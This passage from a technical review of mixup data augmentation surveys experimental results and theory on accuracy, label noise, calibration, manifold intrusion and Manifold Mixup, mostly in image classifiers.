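Part of the gap comes from the choice of weight decay, however. The runs in the table used 0.0001, which suits mixup, while ordinary training does better with 0.0005. In a separate set of runs with PreAct ResNet-18, the error at 0.0001 was 5.53% for ordinary training and 4.24% for mixup. At 0.0005, the error for ordinary training fell to 5.18%, which reduces mixup's gain from 1.29 points to 0.94. That is still more than twice the gain from the gradient penalty.

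On ImageNet the benefit depended on how long the network trained.

| Network | Epochs | Error, ordinary training | Error, mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90 | 23.5% | 23.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 200 | 23.6% | 22.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 90 | 22.1% | 21.5% |
| ResNet-101 | 200 | 22.0% | 20.8% |
| ResNeXt-101 32×4d | 90 | 21.2% | 20.7% |
| ResNeXt-101 32×4d | 200 | 21.3% | 20.1% |

More than doubling the training time did not lower the error of the ordinary networks, but it lowered that of the mixup networks by 0.6 to 1.2 points. The best values of α were between 0.1 and 0.4, much smaller than on CIFAR, and with larger values the network could not fit the data. *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (2023) reports that extra training helps only up to a point, even on small datasets.

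Mixup can make small networks less accurate. On a dataset of spoken commands, mixup with α = 0.2 lowered the test error of VGG-11 from 4.6% to 3.4% but raised that of the smaller LeNet from 10.3% to 11.3%.

### Blended images and blended labels apart

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues also tested the parts of mixup separately, using PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. For each method, the table gives the lower error from the two weight decay settings, and the best strength if the method has one.

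| Change to training | Test error |
|---|---|
| None | 5.18% |
| Blend images, keep the label of the dominant one | 5.17% |
| Gaussian noise on the images | 5.04% |
| Label smoothing | 5.02% |
| Blend images and smooth labels by a fixed amount | 4.98% |
| Mixup among the 200 nearest neighbours | 4.98% |
| Mixup between random pairs | 4.24% |

Blending the images alone gained almost nothing. Softening the labels alone gained 0.16 points, and doing both gained 0.20 when the softness was unrelated to the blend. The gain reached 0.94 points only when the label varied with the blend's position between the two images. This partly addresses the concern that mixup's benefit comes from its labels and has little to do with where the inputs lie, because the benefit depends on both.

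Mixup did much better with random pairs, which are usually far apart in pixel distance, than with near neighbours. This suggests that it doesn't work by making the function smooth over short pixel distances, since blending each image with its closest neighbours should then have worked best.

### Wrong labels and adversarial images

Networks can memorise wrong labels. To test whether mixup prevents this, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues replaced 20%, 50% or 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones and measured the error on correctly labelled test images at the end of training.

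| Random labels | Ordinary training | Dropout | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16.6% | 10.4% | 6.4% |
| 50% | 44.6% | 15.5% | 12.7% |
| 80% | 73.9% | 35.1% | 30.9% |

"mixup: Beyond Empirical Risk Minimization" tests dropout and mixup at several strengths and reports the best models, which for mixup used an α of 8 or 32. When 20% of the training labels were random, the ordinary network reproduced nearly all of the random labels, while the mixup network failed to reproduce 86% of them. Mixup makes a wrong label harder to memorise because the image appears in many blends, each with a different target.

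The results on adversarial images were mixed. The attacks targeted ResNet-101 networks on ImageNet and could change each pixel value by up to 4 on a scale from 0 to 255. The fast gradient sign method takes one step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and its iterative version takes ten smaller steps.

| Attack | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, mixup |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 9.3% | 24.8% |
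| Ten steps | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| One step, computed on another network | 43.0% | 54.0% |
| Ten steps, computed on another network | 42.7% | 59.1% |

Mixup gives almost no protection against an attacker who can take ten steps using the network's gradients, whereas the gradient penalty of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues remained effective against stronger attacks with the same pixel budget. The data-weighted metric may explain the difference. An attacker can move in any direction, including those in which training images hardly differ, where mixup barely penalises the slope. In the two-pixel example, the attacker would exploit the slope of 3, which adds only 0.09 to the penalty.

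Zhang, Deng and colleagues proved that, for networks that fit their training data, the approximate mixup loss is at least as large as an approximation of the loss under a small attack. The size of that attack depends on how well each input aligns with the network's gradient. In a toy dataset with ten dimensions, the worst alignment after training was 0.061. With α = 1, the bound would cover changes of about 2% of the length of the shortest input. They describe the protection as mainly against single-step attacks.

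### Mixup in 2025 and 2026

Mixup is now a standard part of training image classifiers, often combined with other methods. Park and colleagues (2022) noted that the best large-scale results came from alternating at random between mixup and CutMix. In *S^2-FracMix*, Islam, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) also choose at random among several mixing methods, including mixup, CutMix and their own, which pastes altered patches of an image back into the same image and keeps its label. They compare accuracy across datasets and architectures, taking the figures for older methods from earlier papers.

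| Dataset | Network | No mixing | Mixup | S^2-FracMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 78.04% | 79.12% | 82.74% |
| CIFAR-100 | ConvNeXt-T | 78.70% | 81.13% | 84.41% |
| CIFAR-100 | Swin-T | 78.41% | 76.78% | 85.35% |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet-18 | 61.68% | 63.86% | 70.38% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 70.04% | 69.98% | 71.37% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 76.83% | 77.12% | 78.54% |
| ImageNet | ViT-B | 76.7% | 80.8% | 81.2% |

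Mixup's effect on accuracy ranges from a gain of 4.1 points on ViT-B, a large vision transformer, to a loss of 1.6 points on Swin-T. Small convolutional networks gain almost no accuracy from it on ImageNet. Removing mixup from a method that combines it with newer techniques lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy by 0.16 points for ResNet-18 and 1.39 points for ResNeXt-50.

*TreemapMix* (2026), one of the newer variants of mixup, mixes several images at once with weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which generalises the Beta distribution to more than two weights. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues tried such weights in 2017 and found no further gain over mixing pairs.

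Mixup is harder to use without class labels. Moradi, Akbarinodehi and colleagues (2025), in *DReS*, point out that such methods often need labels to mix, which makes them a poor fit for self-supervised and generative training. Pretraining a language model does supply a target, the next word, but words are discrete, so averaging two of them doesn't produce another word. Researchers who apply mixup to text, for example to classify sentences, have to average the vectors that represent the words or sentences, so the mixing no longer happens in input space.

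### Newer theory

In *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) explain mixup without appealing to smoothness. They analyse a three-layer convolutional network on simplified data in which each class has two distinguishing features, such as the nose and tail of an aircraft. In this model, ordinary training learns only one of the two. Mixup blends two images, which weakens the features of each and adds features of the other as noise, so the network can lower its loss only by learning features strong enough to survive the noise. Cropping an image or masking part of it sometimes removes one feature, which forces the network to learn both.

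*Mixup Regularization* (El-Laham, Dalmasso et al., 2025) introduces ProbMix, a version of mixup that runs the network on both original inputs instead of blending them. It combines the two predicted distributions and compares the result with the mixed label. For classifiers, combining the distributions is the same as averaging the two sets of logits. For a linear model, ProbMix gives exactly the same loss as mixup, because averaging before or after a linear function gives the same result.

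For a deep network the two methods differ a great deal, because ProbMix places no constraint on the function between the training points. It still limits confidence, though. Suppose the network gives each of two images a logit of z for the right class and 0 for the other. With λ = 0.7, the averaged logits differ by 0.4z, and the loss is lowest when z is about 2.1. ProbMix had a better average score than mixup on all eight regression datasets tested, where the score measures how much probability the model gives to the right answer. But the differences were smaller than the variation between random splits of the data, and ordinary training beat both methods on two of the datasets. The tests covered tabular data and time series, so it is still unclear whether blended inputs are needed for images.

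Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, uses mixup as an example of an idea with a testable prediction, that logits change roughly linearly with λ along the line between two images. This holds only near the middle of the line. If a two-class network fits the mixed labels perfectly, its probabilities are linear in λ and its logit difference is log(λ/(1 − λ)). That difference is 0 at λ = 0.5, 0.85 at 0.7 and 2.20 at 0.9, whereas extrapolating linearly from the first two values would give 1.69 at 0.9.

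### Mixup as support for the 2017 reply

Mixup works from input space, as Varga and colleagues said, and its gains on classifiers have lasted. But much of their objection doesn't apply to it, because it doesn't limit how fast the output changes per unit of pixel distance. A 1 and a 7 can be much closer in pixel distance than two 7s, yet mixup still trains the output to change completely between the 1 and the 7 and to stay constant between the two 7s. Its success is therefore weak evidence that pixel distance is a good basis for a penalty on slopes.

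The two examples in the reply are also less independent than they look. Both methods use points on straight lines between pairs of images and favour a particular nonzero slope along them. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues noted the connection to WGAN-GP and used mixup to stabilise a GAN on toy data, training the discriminator on blends of real and generated points with λ as the target.

The blends still depend on pixel values, so the midpoint between two photographs looks like a double exposure, unlike a normal photograph. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues tried blending hidden representations instead, at one fixed layer per run. The best layer gave an error of 4.44% on CIFAR-10, slightly worse than the 4.24% from blending the images.

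## Where input mixup hurts

### Blends that land on real images

Mixup labels an even blend of two images as half one class and half the other, whatever the blend looks like. In *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018) give an example from MNIST in which the average of a 1 and a 5 can look like an 8 but is still labeled half 1 and half 5. They call this manifold intrusion, because the blend falls on the data manifold (the small part of input space where realistic images lie) and its label conflicts with the labels there.

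*Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with three points on a line, with class A at 0 and 2 and class B at 1. Mixup blends 0 with 2 and labels every such blend A. If α is large, nearly every mixing weight is close to ½, so these blends land close to 1. Of the nine equally likely ordered pairs of points, two (0 with 2, and 2 with 0) put an A near 1, and one (1 with itself) puts a B there. A network that can't change its output over such a short distance does best by giving A a probability of about 2/3 at the point 1, so it misclassifies that point.

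A small ReLU network trained on these points came close to that figure:

| α | Probability of A at 0 | Probability of A at 1 (true class B) | Probability of A at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.156 | 0.979 |
| 32 | 1.000 | 0.603 | 0.997 |
| 128 | 1.000 | 0.650 | 0.997 |

With α = 1, the blends of 0 and 2 spread along the whole line between them, so few land near 1 and the network classifies that point correctly. The paper also constructs datasets on which mixup fails even at α = 1.

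The error depends on the network being smooth. If a class B point lies between two class A points, a function free to jump could predict B exactly at that point and A immediately around it, which would satisfy both the mixup loss and the ordinary loss. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that on a finite dataset the best mixup classifier fits every training point, without needing to jump there, provided that any point lying on a line between two others has the same class as both.

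Image datasets seem to meet this condition approximately. Chidambaram and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with α = 1024, so almost every blend was half and half. Accuracy on the original training images stayed within 1% of that from ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, the smallest Euclidean distance between a sampled blend and a training image of a third class was 17.7. They consider this large enough for a network to fit both, and they dispute Guo and colleagues' suggestion that collisions explain the damage from a large α on these datasets.

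However, they measured the gap in pixel distance. A blend of a 1 and a 5 could be far from every 8 by that measure and still get nearly the same hidden representation as an 8, so collisions inside the network remain possible.

### Learning how much to mix

Guo and colleagues' remedy, AdaMixUp, learns a separate range of mixing weights for each pair of images. One extra network takes the two images and outputs the range. A second network, the intrusion discriminator, learns to distinguish real images from blends and shares all but its last layer with the classifier. Training pushes the first network towards ranges whose blends the discriminator can identify, which keeps the blends away from real images.

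The experiments compared test error on eight datasets, six of which appear here. The ImageNet runs used small 100 × 100 pixel crops, which partly explains the high error.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Mixup | AdaMixUp |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.52% | 0.57% | 0.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.53% | 4.24% | 3.52% |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.6% | 21.14% | 20.97% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% of the images | 7.68% | 7.88% | 6.85% |
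| CIFAR-100, 20% of the images | 28.47% | 29.39% | 26.72% |
| ImageNet | 53.00% | 54.89% | 49.17% |

Mixup with its default α did worse than ordinary training on four of the eight datasets, including both reduced versions of CIFAR, where a regulariser should help most.

It is less clear how much of AdaMixUp's advantage comes from avoiding collisions, because AdaMixUp also trains on the original images with their own labels, which plain mixup does not. Without the intrusion discriminator, its error on CIFAR-10 was 3.83%, which preserved more than half of its advantage over mixup. On CIFAR-100, removing the discriminator raised its error to 24.75%, much worse than plain mixup.

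On CIFAR-10, the learned ranges for the mixing weight averaged 0.48 to 0.51, so nearly every blend was half and half, which is probably the easiest kind to tell from a real photograph. On SVHN the weights were around 0.93, so the images were hardly mixed at all.

When Guo and colleagues mixed just before the final softmax layer, the error on CIFAR-10 rose from 3.52% to 4.94%, and the discriminator's loss from 0.003 to about 0.49. They suggest that blends are harder to distinguish from real examples in the hidden space than in pixel space. If so, mixing in a latent space can make collisions more common.

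*Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) proposes a simpler remedy, Local Mixup, which gives less weight to blends of distant images. This has a drawback, since most of mixup's gain on CIFAR-10 disappeared when Zhang, Cisse and colleagues mixed each image only with its 200 nearest neighbours.

### Too much mixing

A large α can hurt even if no blend collides with a real image. In *Manifold Mixup*, Verma, Lamb and colleagues (2018) varied α on TinyImageNet with a PreAct ResNet-18. The middle column gives the average weight of the dominant image in a blend, computed from the Beta distribution.

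| α | Average weight of the dominant image | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No mixup | 1.00 | 55.52% |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 56.47% |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 55.49% |
| 1.0 | 0.75 | 52.65% |
| 2.0 | 0.69 | 44.18% |

The best setting raised accuracy by about one point, and the worst lowered it by eleven. On CIFAR-10, with the same architecture and number of epochs (2,000), accuracy stayed between 96.68% and 96.84% for every α from 0.5 to 2.0. So an α that does no harm on one dataset can greatly reduce accuracy on another.

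Input mixup probably hurts on TinyImageNet because the network underfits. When it trains mostly on blends of two images, it has to recognise two of the dataset's 200 classes at once, with few images of each to learn from. The 2017 ImageNet results fit this explanation, because a large α also caused underfitting there.

### Too much training

The main example in *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* is ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without flips or shifts. The mixup network's test accuracy started to fall after about 200 epochs and kept falling, while the ordinary network's did not. The mixup network was still more accurate until about epoch 400. The decline came earlier with less training data and much later with flips and crops, which act like extra clean data.

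The harm does not show up in the training loss, which keeps falling. The loss also cannot reach zero, because the mixed labels are uncertain. With ten balanced classes and α = 1, the lowest possible mixup loss is 0.45.

The paper attributes the decline to label noise. A blend's mixed label is correct only if the true label changes linearly between the two images, which it rarely does, and manifold intrusion is the extreme case in which the blend belongs to neither parent's class. In a simplified regression model, the error in each independent direction of the weights after training time t is

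e^(−μt) · (initial error) + (1 − e^(−μt)) · (error caused by noisy labels),

where μ sets how fast the model learns in that direction. The initial error fades as the model learns the real pattern, while the noise term grows from zero. Test error can therefore fall and then rise. A small simulation behaved this way, and the rise came earlier when every weight was exactly ½, which gives the noisiest labels.

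Switching mixup off partway through training prevented the decline on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, though switching it off too early lost some of the benefit and switching it off too late did not undo the damage. The decline also depends on the test data. With longer mixup training, accuracy kept improving on CIFAR-10 test images with heavy Gaussian noise, even as it fell on two newly collected CIFAR-10 test sets.

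### Mixup as an added term

Another way to limit the damage is to keep the ordinary loss and add the mixup loss to it. Francesco Pinto and colleagues proposed this in 2022 as RegMixup, whose loss is

L(x, y) + η · L(x̃, ỹ),

where (x, y) is a real image with its label, (x̃, ỹ) is a blend, and η sets the weight of the blend. *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023) notes that RegMixup mixes every pair more strongly than usual.

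The three points on a line illustrate why this should help. With a very large α, mixup alone gives the middle point two parts A to one part B, and the ordinary loss adds three parts B. With η = 1, the best probability of A at the middle point falls from 2/3 to 2/6, so the network classifies it correctly. It would misclassify the point again only if η exceeded 3.

The extra term is less effective against overtraining. *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* also trained ResNet-18 with RegMixup for up to 1,200 epochs. With η = 2, the network behaved almost exactly like one trained with plain mixup. With η = 0.1, accuracy still fell eventually, but the decline started later and the network beat plain mixup in the long runs.

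### The dispute over calibration

Ordinary networks tend to be overconfident. *On Mixup Training* (Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues, 2019) found that mixup reduces this overconfidence on several image datasets, including ImageNet, and on text classification. Calibration was best with α between 0.2 and 0.4, and larger values made the networks underconfident. Mixing the images but keeping the dominant image's label did not improve calibration, so the softened labels play a large part in the improvement.

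Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, proved that mixup improves calibration in certain high-dimensional settings. But *On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) had already reported cases in which mixup made calibration worse.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, explain part of the conflict by looking at what happens after training. Temperature scaling can correct a trained classifier's confidence without changing its predicted classes. It divides all the logits by one number, the temperature, chosen to give the best calibration on held-out images. The main comparisons by Thulasidasan and colleagues left this step out.

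Wang and colleagues compared four sizes of residual network on four datasets at three values of α. Before temperature scaling, mixup had the lower calibration error in about 60% of cases. Afterwards it had the higher error in about 82%. These are the results for ResNet-152, with α = 0.5 for mixup:

| Dataset | Ordinary training, before scaling | Mixup, before scaling | Ordinary training, after scaling | Mixup, after scaling |
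|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 2.56% | 9.37% | 0.90% | 1.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.47% | 6.20% | 0.65% | 1.05% |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.7% | 3.85% | 2.42% | 2.57% |
| TinyImageNet | 21.6% | 3.29% | 1.33% | 1.82% |

Both findings can be true at once. For example, suppose half of a two-class test set is easy and half is hard, and both networks get 95% of the easy images and 70% of the hard ones right.

- The ordinary network is 99.7% confident on easy images and 84.5% on hard ones. Its average error is 9.6 points, but its logits are exactly twice as large as they should be, so a temperature of 2 corrects both groups.
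- The mixup network is 88% confident on easy images and 76% on hard ones. Its average error is only 6.5 points, but it is underconfident on one group and overconfident on the other. Raising all its confidences helps the easy images and hurts the hard ones, and no temperature brings the average error below about 6.5.

The mixup network starts out better calibrated, but it has lost some of the difference between easy and hard images, and adjusting a single number cannot restore it.

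Wang and colleagues attribute this loss to the softened labels. Networks trained on softened labels without mixed images had a higher error after scaling than networks trained on mixed images with the original labels. The softened labels, which reduce overconfidence, therefore also seem to limit how well scaling can correct the network afterward. But the networks trained on mixed images with the original labels were less accurate than those trained with full mixup.

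The harm is small in practice. In the table, mixup's disadvantage after temperature scaling is at most half a point, and the largest gap on CIFAR-100 was 1.1 points, for ResNet-152 with α = 1. With α = 0.1 on CIFAR-100, all four mixup networks were better calibrated before and after scaling. Mixup with a small α is often an improvement for engineers who do not use temperature scaling.

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues recover the output for each original image from two blends of the same pair. If the outputs are linear, as mixup encourages, and the first image has weights of 0.8 and 0.4, the blends give f₁ = 0.8a + 0.2b and f₂ = 0.4a + 0.6b, so the output for the first image is a = (3f₁ − f₂)/2. Applied only at test time, this lowered the error of ResNet-152 on CIFAR-100 after scaling from 3.52% to 1.67%, but an ensemble with the same computing budget did as well. Applied during training,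 it lets the network learn from the original labels, and Wang and colleagues report better accuracy and calibration than with mixup.

### Newer work on confidence

Newer papers criticize mixup's images as well as its labels. *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) argues that pixel blends look so unlike real photographs that what a network learns from them about confidence transfers poorly to real images. It proposes mixing the content of images instead of their pixels.

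*SAMix* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) studies continual learning, in which a network learns new classes in sequence without forgetting old ones. The researchers argue that straight-line mixing may worsen calibration there because old and new classes are unbalanced and the hidden representations drift. Their method assigns each class a fixed target vector of length 1 in latent space. The straight-line midpoint of two targets is shorter than 1 (about 0.67 with ten classes), so they mix targets along the arc between them. They still blend the images pixel by pixel and, like RegMixup, add the mixed loss to the ordinary one. They report gains in accuracy and calibration.

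Mixup can also make a network a worse teacher in knowledge distillation, where a small student network learns to match the probabilities of a large teacher. Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, cite earlier work showing that a teacher trained with mixup gives a poorer signal because its outputs are too smooth. They apply mixup only while training the student. The teacher then makes predictions on blended inputs it never saw in training, and much of its uncertainty comes from their unfamiliarity rather than from similarity between classes. Even so, on CIFAR and ImageNet the students became more accurate, and their overconfidence fell by a factor of about ten.

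### Attacks that leave the line

Input mixup can greatly improve accuracy on adversarial images when the attacker takes only one step, but the advantage nearly disappears when the attacker takes many steps, as it did in the ImageNet tests of 2017. On CIFAR-10, Verma and colleagues measured 36.3% accuracy under a single-step attack with ordinary training and 71.5% with input mixup. They quote 56.1%, from another paper, for adversarial training, so this test alone would rank mixup above a method designed to resist attacks.

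Mixup trains the network only on lines between training images. The corner pixels of every MNIST training image are black, so they are also black in every blend. In a linear classifier, the weight on a corner pixel therefore has no effect on the mixup loss. If that weight were 1,000, an attacker could change the output a great deal by brightening the pixel slightly. Chidambaram and colleagues make the general point that in linear models, any part of the weights perpendicular to all the training data has no effect on the mixup loss.

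Input mixup barely penalises slopes in directions where images hardly differ, though CIFAR images vary at least a little in nearly every direction, so few directions are completely unpenalised. A single-step attack uses only the direction that looks worst at the original image. A multi-step attack recomputes the direction at each step, so it is more likely to find one that mixup left steep.

### Choosing which pairs to mix

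Some researchers use selective mixup to prepare a classifier for shifted data. It blends only certain pairs, such as images of the same class from different sources or images of different classes from the same source. They hope the network will ignore differences between the sources, such as the background or the type of camera.

Choosing the pairs also changes how often each kind of image appears in training. Suppose 90% of the images belong to class A and 10% to class B. Random pairs keep this ratio on average. If every pair must contain one image of each class, the average label is half A and half B, as if each B image appeared nine times as often as each A image. Rebalancing is an old technique for handling test data with more evenly balanced classes.

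In 2023, Damien Teney and colleagues argued that this resampling accounts for much of the improvement from selective mixup, independently of the blending. *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (2024) also lists a finding that selective mixup and resampling are equivalent. A fair test of selective mixup therefore needs a baseline that trains on the same pairs of images without blending them. Without that baseline, a gain on shifted data is weak evidence that smoothness between images helped.

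## Mixup on hidden representations

Input mixup averages pixel values, so training cannot change the blend of two images, even if it looks like a third class. Training can change hidden representations, and Manifold Mixup, which Verma and colleagues proposed in 2018, makes use of this by blending the representations of two images at a randomly chosen layer. Comparing it with input mixup is close to the test needed to address the 2017 objection, because the same operation is applied at the input and at hidden layers of the same networks.

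### The algorithm

A training step has five parts:

1. Pick a layer k at random from a list of eligible layers, which may include the input.
2. Run two batches of images through the network as far as layer k.
3. Draw a weight λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution, and blend the two batches' hidden representations and labels in the proportions λ and 1 − λ.
4. Run the blended representations through the remaining layers.
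5. Compute the loss against the blended labels and update all the weights, including those before layer k.

If the list of layers contains only the input, the method is the same as input mixup. As in input mixup, the second batch is a shuffled copy of the first. All examples in a batch are mixed at the same layer with the same λ. For the PreAct ResNets in the main experiments, the list contained the input and the outputs of the first two groups of residual blocks.

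Manifold Mixup avoids one difficulty of measuring smoothness in latent space, which is that the scale of a hidden representation is arbitrary. If a layer's activations are rescaled and the next layer's weights compensate, blends of those activations are rescaled by the same factor, so the network's output on them stays the same.

### Why each class should become flat

Suppose a layer has a single unit, which outputs 0 for one cat, 2 for another cat and 4 for a dog. Mixing the outputs for the first cat and the dog equally gives 2, with the label half cat, half dog. The second cat's output is also 2, but its label is cat, so no function of this unit can fit both. Manifold Mixup can remove this conflict by training the layer to output 0 for the second cat. Input mixup can't move the points it mixes, so when the same conflict arises there, the network has to compromise.

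Variation within a class does not always cause a conflict. If we add a second unit and place the cats at (0, 0) and (0, 2) and the dogs at (4, 0) and (4, 2), the label of every blend depends only on the first unit, so the cats can differ in the second. A class's representations need to be flat only in the directions that point towards other classes.

Verma and colleagues prove a general version for a dataset with d classes, mixed at one hidden layer. They assume unlimited capacity, so the layers before the mixing point can map each image to any point in the hidden layer's space, and the layers after it can compute any function. If the hidden layer has at least d − 1 dimensions, the mixup loss can reach zero, and the best function from that layer to the labels is linear. The proof puts each class at one corner of a shape with d corners, such as a triangle for three classes. A blend then lies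 on an edge between two corners, and a linear function gives it exactly the blended label. The proof uses a loss that is zero when the prediction equals the label. With cross-entropy, the loss reaches its lowest possible value instead of zero.

If a layer has H dimensions and there are d classes, with H larger than d − 1, each class can spread over H − d + 1 dimensions without raising the loss. With ten classes, that is three dimensions in a 12-unit layer and 503 in a 512-unit layer, because the theorem requires flatness in only nine directions at either width. Verma and colleagues write that most directions will be empty in larger layers, but their formula implies this only for layers not much wider than the number of classes.

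The Manifold Mixup paper tested whether it matters that the earlier layers change their representations. It stopped the gradient at the mixing layer, so those layers could not adapt to the mixed representations. On CIFAR-10 the error was 4.33%, better than with no mixup (4.83%) but worse than with input mixup (3.82%) or full Manifold Mixup (2.95%). Stopping the gradient also gave the early layers fewer updates, which may account for some of the lost accuracy.

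### Accuracy against input mixup

The table shows test error, averaged over five runs, with α = 1 for input mixup and α = 2 for Manifold Mixup.

| Dataset | Network | No mixup | Input mixup | Manifold Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet18 | 4.83% | 3.82% | 2.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet34 | 4.64% | 2.88% | 2.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 3.99% | 2.92% | 2.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | PreActResNet18 | 24.01% | 22.11% | 20.34% |
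| CIFAR-100 | PreActResNet34 | 23.55% | 20.53% | 18.35% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 21.72% | 18.89% | 18.04% |
| SVHN | PreActResNet18 | 2.89% | 2.76% | 2.27% |

Manifold Mixup has the best result in every row, but some of its margins over input mixup depend on how well input mixup performed. The original mixup experiments reached 21.1% error on CIFAR-100 with PreActResNet18 after 200 epochs, about a point lower than the 22.11% here after 1,200. Compared with the original result, Manifold Mixup's lead falls from 1.77 points to 0.76. In a separate series on CIFAR-10, its lead at equal α grew from 0.08 points at α = 0.5 to 0.50 at α = 2.

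On TinyImageNet, Manifold Mixup's best accuracy was 58.70%, about two points above input mixup's best. Too much mixing also lowers Manifold Mixup's accuracy, though less than it lowers input mixup's. At α = 2, Manifold Mixup's accuracy fell to 48.14%, four points above input mixup's at the same α.

The improvement in test likelihood is larger. The negative log-likelihood is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right class. On CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet18, it was 0.190 with no mixup, 0.186 with input mixup and 0.137 with Manifold Mixup, or typical probabilities of 83%, 83% and 87%. On SVHN, input mixup worsened the negative log-likelihood from 0.136 to 0.212, while Manifold Mixup improved it slightly, to 0.122.

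Verma and colleagues also trained PreActResNet34 on ordinary CIFAR-100 images and tested it on distorted ones. The table gives some of the accuracies, with the better of two strengths for input mixup.

| Change to the test images | No mixup | Input mixup | Manifold Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by up to 20° | 52.96% | 56.48% | 60.08% |
| Rotation by up to 40° | 33.82% | 37.73% | 42.13% |
| Shearing by up to 28.6° | 55.92% | 60.01% | 62.85% |
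| Zooming out to 140% | 19.34% | 42.02% | 45.29% |
| Zooming out to 180% | 7.98% | 18.11% | 15.68% |
| Zooming in on the central 60% | 12.68% | 13.75% | 11.49% |

Manifold Mixup was the most accurate method on 13 of the 17 distortions tested, but not on the strongest zooms, whether in or out. Like input mixup, it did not significantly protect against multi-step adversarial attacks.

### Which layers matter

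Manifold Mixup sometimes mixes at the input, so the main comparison does not isolate the effect of mixing hidden representations. A test that varies which layers can be mixed separates input mixing from hidden mixing. Layer 0 is the input, and layers 1 to 3 are the outputs of successive groups of residual blocks in PreActResNet18.

| Layers that may be mixed | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
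|---|---|---|
| None | 95.27% | 76.40% |
| 0 | 96.73% | 78.15% |
| 1 | 96.10% | 78.72% |
| 2 | 95.19% | 76.50% |
| 1, 2 | 96.35% | 78.69% |
| 2, 3 | 95.32% | 76.46% |
| 1, 2, 3 | 96.51% | 79.31% |
| 0, 1 | 96.94% | 78.93% |
| 0, 1, 2 | 97.23% | 79.60% |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 96.92% | 80.18% |

Mixing only at layer 2 has no effect on either dataset. On CIFAR-10, no set of hidden layers does as well as the input alone, but adding layers 1 and 2 to the input gains half a point. On CIFAR-100, mixing at layers 1, 2 and 3 beats mixing at the input alone by 1.16 points, and adding the input gains another 0.87. Every set of hidden layers did better with the input included, so mixing at hidden layers adds to the benefit of input mixing but does not replace it.

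The hidden-layer runs in the original mixup experiments fit this pattern. Mixing at even the best hidden layer gave slightly higher error than mixing the inputs. From the shallowest layer to the deepest, the errors on CIFAR-10 were 4.44%, 4.56%, 5.39%, 5.43% and 5.15%, taking the better of two weight decay settings, compared with 5.18% for ordinary training. The gain had disappeared by the third of these layers, which roughly corresponds to layer 2 in the table.

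Mixing at a deep layer seems to regularise less. In the 2017 runs, networks that mixed at deeper layers benefited more from strong weight decay, which suggests that mixing alone did not regularise them enough. Verma and colleagues found that the training loss fell fastest when they mixed at the deepest layer. Weaker regularisation is useful if input mixup makes a network underfit, but it could also explain why deep mixing on its own helps so little. The layers before the mixing point only receive unmixed images.

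### How much flatter the classes become

To measure flattening, Verma and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST and computed the singular values of each class's hidden representations. These values describe how far the points extend along each of several perpendicular directions, from widest to narrowest. In a flat class, most of them are small. The figures below come from the first hidden layer. The last column is the sum of the smaller values divided by the largest, a ratio that removes the effect of the layer's arbitrary scale.

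| Training | Largest singular value | Sum of the others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 51.73 | 78.67 | 1.52 |
| Weight decay | 33.76 | 73.36 | 2.17 |
| Dropout | 28.83 | 77.47 | 2.69 |
| Input mixup | 33.46 | 66.89 | 2.00 |
| Manifold Mixup | 31.65 | 40.98 | 1.29 |

Manifold Mixup reduces the sum of the smaller values by 48%, and input mixup reduces it by 15%. But Manifold Mixup also reduces the largest value by 39%, so much of the drop is a general shrinking of the representation. The ratio of the sum to the largest value is about 15% lower with Manifold Mixup than in the baseline, which means its classes are flatter. The other three methods raise this ratio, making the classes rounder.

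A second experiment, which used a narrow layer of 30 units after three hidden layers, gives better evidence of real flattening. The largest singular value was nearly the same with Manifold Mixup (14.43) as without it (14.68), while most of the smaller ones shrank a lot, which a change of scale can't produce. The effect was weaker when the narrow layer came right after the first hidden layer, as one would expect if early layers lack the capacity that the theorem assumes. The singular values of all ten classes taken together showed no clear change, so the flattening happens within classes.

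All of these networks were small and trained on MNIST. The only measurement for CIFAR-10 is indirect. It is the error of a classifier that labels each test image by its nearest neighbours in the hidden space of PreActResNet18, which was 6.09% after ordinary training, 5.54% after input mixup and 5.16% after Manifold Mixup. Distances between hidden representations therefore predicted class better after either form of mixup than after ordinary training.

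Flattening class representations may do harm that accuracy doesn't measure, because it removes differences between images of the same class, much as feature collapse does. Manifold Mixup does lower the network's confidence in the regions between classes, but this helps with unfamiliar images only if their representations fall in those regions.
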